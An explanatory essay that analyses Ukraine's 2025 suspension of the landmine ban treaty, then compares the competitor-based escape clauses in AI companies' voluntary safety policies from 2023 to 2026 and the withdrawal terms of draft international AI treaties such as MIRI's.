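Ukraine joined the landmine ban in 2006 with about 6.4 million anti-personnel mines in storage. It missed the four-year deadline for destroying them, but between 2015 and 2020, while fighting Russian-backed forces in the east, it cut the stock from 5.6 million to 3.4 million. In 2016 and 2018 it asked for a solution for members under attack by a non-party. It got no response, according to *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), a defence of the suspension written in a personal capacity by two Ukrainian defence ministry lawyers, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov.

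After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian forces used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. Ukraine has been investigating reports that its own forces fired such mines into the area around Izium that year, when Russia held the city.

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the treaty. Campaigners replied that Ukraine could not legally leave during a war. The bill the government sent to parliament in July provided for a suspension instead. Parliament passed it on 15 July with 299 votes. Human Rights Watch (2025) criticised the government for completing the process within days, without public consultation. Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that the suspension is to last until Russia's armed aggression has completely stopped.

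Ukraine's notice to the Secretary-General, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long. It refers to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without citing an article or giving reasons. Ukraine sent it on 18 July and dated the suspension from 17 July.

The law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argues that it joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It says that it could not have foreseen the present war, and that Russian leaders intend to destroy Ukraine as a nation. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), the foreign ministry added that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage" and restricted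 Ukraine's right under the UN Charter to defend itself.

Ukraine's government told parliament that it preferred suspension to withdrawal because the country shared the treaty's principles and intended to comply again once the military threat had ended.

### The legal objections

In a September paper, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued against the suspension. It argued that the words "under any circumstances" include war, whoever started it, that the ban on reservations rules out unilateral exceptions, and that Article 20 shows the drafters meant to keep members bound during a conflict. Ukraine may not have expected a war on this scale, the paper said, but it could have foreseen some war when it accepted the treaty. In its view, the withdrawals of the other five states are no precedent, because those states were at peace and used the treaty's withdrawal procedure.

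Human Rights Watch also argues that Article 62 does not apply, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves aside questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities. This argument weakens the legal basis Ukraine chose, but it does not by itself show that the suspension is unlawful, since other rules of international law govern the effect of war on treaties.

Another weakness in Ukraine's argument is that the extent of its obligation has not changed, although keeping it is now a far greater burden, as it is for a state whose rival rearms. Ukraine also cannot infer a right to suspend from the right to withdraw, as a defender of Russia's suspension of New START could try to, because Article 20 of the landmine ban prevents a withdrawal from taking effect during a war.

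The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (April 2026) interprets the suspension as an attempt to establish reciprocity with Russia and finds it problematic under treaty law. Ukraine owes its obligations to the other members, none of which had attacked it. Suspending the treaty towards members such as Belgium or Norway affects Russia only by exposing Russian soldiers to mines.

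### The other members' response

Human Rights Watch urged members to object by 17 October 2025, three months after Ukraine's suspension began, because the Vienna Convention normally gives other parties at least three months to object. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected that day, Norway on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine, and France, New Zealand, Australia and Britain also sent communications or made statements. These ten governments were a small share of the more than 160 members. Many of the others may have disagreed with Ukraine but been unwilling to criticise a country under invasion.

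The treaty's members met in Geneva in December 2025. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), they "noted with regret" the five withdrawals but did not dispute those states' right to leave. They affirmed in Ukraine's case that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", and called on Ukraine to engage with them as a member. The five departing states, still members that week, all took part, but Ukraine is not on the list of participants.

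When a treaty's members agree on how to read it, their reading carries weight, but Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued beforehand that a meeting of the members has no power to judge violations. They also thought the meeting's opinion would carry little authority with Ukraine after the members had failed for ten years to deal with an attack on one of them. No court is available to settle the question.

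Ukraine's suspension of the treaty was still in dispute in December 2026. Global Rift reports that Ukraine kept it in place, while Canada, the UN and legal experts maintained that the treaty does not allow suspension. On 30 November the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone and under any circumstances, must be condemned (ICRC (2026)).

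### Changed danger or a failed ban

The exits can be read as a justified response to a greater danger. Sydorenko and Ivasiv argue in *Security vs. Norms* (2025) that eastern European states signed in the optimism after the Cold War, partly because they saw the treaty as a step towards joining NATO and the EU. Russia's refusal to join and its use of mines then put its neighbours at a disadvantage. On this reading, Article 20 worked as intended, because the five states gave their reasons, waited six months and left before any war reached them. There is little sign that the danger was a pretext, and even MAG, a mine-clearance charity that opposed the withdrawals, acknowledged the neighbours' "legitimate fears".

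Norway also belongs to NATO and borders Russia, yet it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension, so the danger alone does not explain which states left. Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, so it may need mines less than Finland or Lithuania does. The military value of the banned mines is also disputed. The director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines said they would "do nothing to help against Russia". Zavorotko and Plotnikov answer that Ukrainians watched Russian mines stop their army's offensive. But those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, so the failed offensive does not show how much the banned mines add.

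The opposite reading is that the ban failed when people most needed it. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Such a treaty is meant to protect civilians whatever the enemy does, so its supporters do not accept a rival's failure to join as a reason to leave. If members keep the ban only while they feel safe, it mainly restrains countries that were unlikely to lay mines anyway.

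Despite the withdrawals, the treaty still had 162 members in December 2026, and 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) notes that Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The withdrawals can explain almost none of those casualties, because the first three took effect only on 27 December that year.

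The two readings are partly compatible. Russia's neighbours may have had good reason to leave, and the ban may still be weakest in countries that border a hostile state outside the treaty.

### How the wartime rule backfired

The wartime rule blocked Ukraine's lawful withdrawal but did not keep it observing the treaty willingly. Within three weeks of the decree on withdrawal, Ukraine announced a suspension, which the treaty does not mention. The other members received no explanation in the notice and no warning before the suspension began, both of which a proper withdrawal would have given them. A clause that forbids exit in a crisis may therefore push a state towards an exit that the treaty does not provide, on worse terms for the other members.

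The rule probably affected the five neighbours too, because it made waiting riskier. A state that expects an attack has to give notice at least six months before the attack comes, or remain bound throughout the war. This may have encouraged the five to leave while they were still at peace, though none of them gave it as a reason.

Holding Ukraine to the treaty also had some benefits. The other members can still treat any mine Ukraine lays as a violation, and they are barred from helping it obtain mines. Finland and Lithuania can now supply Ukraine without breaking the treaty, but on the members' reading Ukraine would break it by accepting. Ukraine has also promised to return, which it might not have done if it had been free to withdraw. Accepting the suspension would have opened "a back door" for any state at war, as Rune Dale-Andresen says in Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*.

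The drafters could have let a member under attack by a non-party suspend the ban on set conditions, such as giving notice and recording every minefield. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly let a party at war suspend most of its limits. But such an exception would have allowed mines in the wars where armies most want them. Civilians made up at least 84 per cent of the people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025, so the drafters had good reason to refuse the exception, even if a member at war might ignore the ban.

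## AI companies' safety pledges that lapse when competitors move ahead, 2023–2026

Lithuania and its neighbours left the landmine ban because of Russia, which had never joined it. An AI company that publishes a safety pledge is in a similar position from the start, since the pledge binds none of its competitors. Several companies have therefore set out what they may do if a competitor goes ahead without similar precautions. These were the first AI commitments with escape clauses tied to rivals' conduct.

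These safety pledges are voluntary company policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy. A typical policy names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have before it releases, or in some cases trains, a model with that ability. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

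A company can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, but the company doesn't have to give advance notice and can publish the new version the day it takes effect. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI address those laws in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The escape clauses discussed here are in the companies' voluntary policies.

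### Anthropic's rule of 2023 and its reversal

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more powerful models but could not yet meet the precautions for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

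Anthropic (2023) did not allow competitors' models to lower the safety level of its own. A model's level depended on how much danger it added to what people could already do with tools such as search engines, a comparison that expressly excluded other companies' language models. The level could fall if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

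The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it. A competitor that merely had poor safeguards would not have met this test. In such an emergency, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Governments might know more about the rival than Anthropic did, and they would not profit from the loosening.

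By May 2025 the policy had nearly reversed this rule. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The policy's changelog lists many changes from 2024 and 2025 but not this one.

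The footnote's words "on track to imminently pass" would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a prediction about a rival. The International Court of Justice did not allow Hungary to act on a prediction in the Danube dams case. The duties attached to the exception work somewhat like the fixed cost of using an escape clause in Rosendorff and Milner's model, because Anthropic would have had to tell its own customers that AI had become seriously dangerous. But the footnote set no minimum level for the safeguards.

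### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI added a more detailed clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with *Critical* capability could open new ones. The clause applies if another leading developer develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards.

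OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions.

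Of the company clauses, OpenAI's most closely resembles the escalator clauses of the London naval treaties, because it loosens one category, leaves the rest unchanged and requires an announcement. Its trigger is stricter than that of Anthropic's clause from the same spring, because the rival must actually have acted. However, OpenAI has no right to inspect a competitor. It can see a public release but may not see all the safeguards behind it, and it may never learn of a model that a competitor uses only internally. The framework also does not define what counts as rigorous confirmation.

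The floor is weaker than it looks because it moves with the competitor. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI required 8 but a competitor released a dangerous model with 2, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 3. A third company with the same clause could also drop to 3, and both could truthfully say they were more careful than the first competitor. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would assess only its own contribution, and several contributions that look small can add up to a large risk.

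A competitor's weak safeguards could also change OpenAI's decision about a model without OpenAI invoking this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it ordinarily considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the floor and the other special conditions do not apply to this routine assessment.

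Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection, after examining which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. If the paper is right that the framework guarantees no safeguards, the clause matters less, because OpenAI would have considerable freedom without it.

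### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 went further by making adoption of the whole framework conditional. The company wrote that adopting the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations across the field adopted similar ones. The clause required neither an announcement nor a dangerous release by a competitor, and it set no minimum level of safeguards. The September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* kept the argument that some precautions work only if the whole industry takes them, but dropped the sentence about adoption.

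The February policy also had a narrower provision that let the company adjust its recommended security level for model weights if, for example, a model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks" (Google DeepMind, 2025). This is a better reason for loosening than the one in Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses. If people have used a rival's model for a year without serious harm, that is some evidence that the original precautions were excessive. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses respond to a rival's dangerous model, which gives no such evidence, so they rest only on the argument that one company's restraint no longer makes much difference.

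Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) allows the company to consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". It may also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. For models that can accelerate AI research, the framework keeps the security comparison but does not list other companies' models as a consideration for deployment safeguards.

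Meta's escape clause is less explicit. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" probably has the same effect as a competitor clause, because a model that only repeats what a rival's model already makes possible may not cross the threshold. Meta published a second version in 2026. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, lists Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with the three companies above, among those that consider risk relative to competitors' models.

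| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must disclose | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Company, consulting governments | The case for loosening, as far as possible | None stated |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Board, consulting the Trust | The overall risk, including from its own models | None stated |
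| OpenAI, April 2025 | Confirmed High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | More protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Company | Nothing specific to the let-out | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Company | Nothing specific to the let-out | For security, may match similar models |

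The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, presents this as a choice between two baselines. A company can compare its model with the world at a fixed date or with the world as it is now, including competitors' models. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could handicap a company, depending on what others do. With a moving baseline, every careless release makes the next one look less dangerous.

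### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a version that no longer promises to pause unilaterally. The company had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the industry recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

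The company's main reason for the revision is competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could make the world less safe. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported the revision as the end of the company's pledge to pause.

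Anthropic (2026) added three reasons in an accompanying post. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, so the company had only a weak case for asking others to act. The American government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

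The last reason is a good one for changing the policy, since promising to do the impossible amounts to promising to stop. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also said it had met the existing level, which it activated in May 2025, at reasonable cost. So Anthropic gave up the pledge before reaching the levels where keeping it was likely to be expensive.

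The argument from competition is harder to assess. One company's pause may not reduce total risk if others quickly take its place. But the argument also holds only if a pause would not lead others to slow down, and if the good Anthropic does as a leading developer outweighs the danger it adds. A company that wanted to keep selling its best models would reach the same conclusion, so outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's motives from the decision alone. Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning in 2023.

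### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two require delays involving *highly capable* models. Anthropic defined these as models that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, for example by fitting two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

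The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall precautions and delay until it can. The third applies if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

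These commitments leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all a few months from a highly capable model, and one competitor is careless. Neither of the first two commitments requires Anthropic to wait, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. This situation seems at least as likely as the ones the commitments cover, and it is where a unilateral pledge would matter most.

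The revision also made missing information about competitors work in Anthropic's favor. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that a competitor was behaving dangerously. Now the duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Unlike Japan's silence about its battleships in 1938, a competitor's secrecy releases Anthropic from this duty without Anthropic having to argue its case. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

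Some protections remain whatever competitors do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards to stop its models from helping people with basic training make chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced models, it promises work such as security research and detailed monitoring of its own AI development, but no particular level of safety. It also publishes goals for this work, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments".

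The disclosure rules are stricter than before. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it considers the risk from AI across the industry high and relies partly on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under the 2025 escape clause, the Trust had only a right to be consulted.

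### A replacement, not a use of the let-out

Anthropic did not use the escape clause in its earlier policy, which applied only if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic described a situation in which a careful developer might have to continue development. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed its promise because of what competitors might do.

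Using the escape clause would also have had narrower effects than the revision did. Anthropic would have lowered particular safeguards in response to a particular competitor, acknowledged the danger and pressed for regulation, but kept the pledge to pause in its policy. The revision removed that pledge for all competitors and all future models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the pledge dated from the first version of the policy, and its basic elements had carried over into every version up to 2.2.

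The distinction matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on such a pledge, although it is arguably mostly formal. The let-out was a footnote to the section on changing the policy, so using it would also have required a change approved by the board, and the motive was much the same in both cases. But the 2025 policy stated one condition on which Anthropic might loosen its safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its central promise without that condition being met. A carefully drafted trigger does little to limit a company that can rewrite its pledge at will.

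Later versions have softened the change slightly. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause when its policy did not require it. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix. The July version also narrowed the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic would not treat a model as having crossed it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Because the original definition of a highly capable model used the same measure, the duty to delay probably also takes effect later as a result.

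### Offers to slow down together

In mid-2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did so too. This goes beyond the appendix of its policy, which requires Anthropic to match careful competitors' precautions but not their speed. Unlike a party to a treaty with an exit clause, which is bound until it withdraws, a company that makes this kind of offer is free until the others act.

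OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the measure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

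Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results and can make them more capable without improving their predictions of text.

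These offers differ in how clearly they state what would end the restraint. Anthropic's policy is the clearest, because the company's duty to delay ends when it loses a significant lead or when one close competitor is careless. Anthropic's mid-2026 statement implies that restraint would end if others sped up or if nobody could verify that they had slowed down, but it doesn't specify an event. OpenAI's proposal would let a company pass a limit once it has shown adequate safeguards. Competitors would still need to agree on what they could do if one of them passed a limit without those safeguards, and on who would decide that it had.

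## Exit terms in draft AI treaties, 2023–2026

Unlike an AI company's safety pledge, which the company can rewrite at any time, a treaty binds its members until they leave on the terms it sets. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model may be. Researchers have drafted some that would, but disagree about how a state should be able to leave.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Council of Europe opened the first general treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with all three principles. It enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. Under Article 35, a party can withdraw at any time by notifying the Council's Secretary General, without giving a reason. The withdrawal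 takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends.

Such an easy exit is unlikely to cause trouble between military rivals. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, so a government alarmed by a rival's military AI could respond without leaving.

The United States and China have agreed to less than the draft treaties propose. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because President Donald Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese statement calls them the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The talks and the reporting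 channel don't limit either country's AI, so neither government needs an exit clause to stop taking part.

In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Either government could drop such an understanding without notice, and the other might not find out, since outsiders can rarely see whether a person took part in a military decision.

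In late September, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Mahmood (2026) in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, nothing in it legally compels the companies to act, so they can stop complying as freely as they can change their own safety policies.

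Mahmood reports that American policymakers want a bigger lead before they negotiate an AI agreement with China. American labs are six to twelve months ahead by some estimates, and the policymakers would like to extend this by up to two years, so that China would prefer an early deal to a worse one later. Mahmood argues that strategic arms control has worked only between equals, or when the weaker side had decided that it could not win. Japan had arguably decided this when it accepted a lower ratio of capital ships in 1922, and it later ended the treaty because of that ratio. If an AI treaty preserved a large American lead, China might eventually want to leave for the same reason.

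### Two early proposals

A draft treaty from 2023 would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and regulate those trained with 10²¹ to 10²⁴. This ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Members would review the limits every year.

The 2023 draft's withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's, including the duty to state the extraordinary events behind the withdrawal, but notice goes to the UN Secretary-General and runs for six months instead of three. The draft leaves disputes to consultation and other peaceful means of the parties' choice. It places no duties on a state that has left, so a state could build data centres during the notice period and start a banned training run the day after it ended.

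In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. "Conditional" refers to when a pause begins, not when a state may leave.

### How the MIRI draft handles disputes

The most detailed exit terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the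 monitoring.

The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibits research that would make AI substantially more capable or much cheaper to train. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is a *covered chip cluster* and must be in a monitored facility. Members can still run existing AI models on these clusters.

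Under Article XI, a member that suspects a violation notifies the suspected state, the Council and the head of the technical body. The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining member can take it to the Council, which may order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the forcible measures in Article XII.

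Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They cut this to five because AI develops quickly, and think even that may be too long. They hope members will then wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The suspected state must meet these deadlines, but the Council has no time limit for its ruling. A member can also ask for a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council can order one only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own verification programmes and giving them everything the technical body learns. If one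 of them became convinced that the other was cheating but could not get an inspection, it would have to choose between staying, leaving and using force.

### Leaving without chips

Article XV of the MIRI draft makes the agreement unlimited in duration. It uses the standard supreme-interests clause, so each member judges for itself whether it has grounds to leave, but it requires twelve months' notice to the technical body. Unlike the NPT and the 2023 draft, it does not require a withdrawing state to say what extraordinary events led it to leave. This omission is surprising because the draft is otherwise so strict. An explanation would give the other members a claim they could check, and might alert them to a danger that threatened them too.

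During the twelve months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or use dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer all its covered chip clusters, and equipment such as machines for making advanced chips, to Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable.

Withdrawing from an arms treaty normally restores a freedom the state had given up. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences. A state that left the MIRI agreement under its exit terms, however, would have fewer chips than it had as a member.

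Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one country's exit to race towards ASI might lead others to follow. They cite North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. For the notice period, they cite the Outer Space Treaty, which requires one year's notice. They acknowledge that the duties the agreement places on a withdrawing country go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

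Other provisions in the draft are meant to limit what a member could build after withdrawing. The Council may cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no member can stockpile enough to build ASI soon after it leaves. Chip sales between members are presumed to be approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment are not, because a country could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. Chips usually last only a few years, but a factory could keep producing them for much longer.

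These terms are suited to restraining a member that wants to leave in order to race, but they fit badly with the usual purpose of a supreme-interests clause. A government that discovered a rival secretly building ASI and gave notice under Article XV would have to dismantle its own data centres over the following year while the rival carried on. The draft's remedy is to stop the rival's project, by force if necessary, which follows from the belief that ASI would endanger everyone, whoever built it. A government that believed it could control ASI, and that its rival was about to have it, would probably ignore the withdrawal procedure. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves.

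The terms are also hard on members with more ordinary grievances. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, and the other states can only make recommendations. A country outside the Council that could not accept an amendment would have to give up its chips to avoid being bound by it.

### Force against a state that has left

Article XII authorises *Protective Actions*, which can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may use them if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing ASI in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member must first try measures such as sanctions. Under Article XV, a state remains exposed to Protective Actions after it withdraws, and it acknowledges that handing over its chips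 helps the other members avoid taking Protective Actions.

The draft guards against pretexts for force more thoroughly than against pretexts for withdrawal. A member that takes a Protective Action may not use it to gain territory, change a government or take resources. As soon as security permits, the member must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary, disproportionate or wrongly targeted. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

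Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. The members can promise one another not to call a strike aggression, but they cannot take legal protection away from a state that never joined. For a former member, the Vienna Convention lets a treaty provide that some duties outlast withdrawal. But lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, so a state's advance consent to an attack on itself may have no legal effect.

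The precedents are also too weak to support the article. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea in Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a former member, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions for a nuclear test and authorised no military action. They also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran was a member of the NPT at the time, and the strikes gave it a much better case for withdrawing. A member of the MIRI agreement could likewise cite a Protective Action against it as the extraordinary event that justifies its withdrawal.

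Scher and colleagues list some stronger barriers to withdrawal that governments could add. American and Chinese officials could install mutual "killswitches" in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Manufacturers could fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries, which could stop approving the chips of a state that left. Members could also put important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it. If these methods worked, they could punish withdrawal without bombing. The draft does not require any of them for withdrawal, although Article VII allows remote deactivation as one option for chips whose use cannot be verified.

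### What Finke would ask of an exit condition

Finke starts from a compute cap like MIRI's but makes more pessimistic assumptions about enforcement. In this scenario, NATO's members and China have signed, some state outside the agreement has a modest ability to build frontier AI, and no member can switch off another's chips. Members comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

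A state may want an agreement's limits to end because the agreement has achieved its purpose, or it may want to leave before then. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified what would count as achieving that purpose. They mostly address early withdrawal, and the environmental agreements add a waiting period. A party to the Paris Agreement on climate change cannot give notice until the agreement has bound it for three years, and must wait another year after giving notice before it can leave. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer has the same rule, except that the first period is four years.

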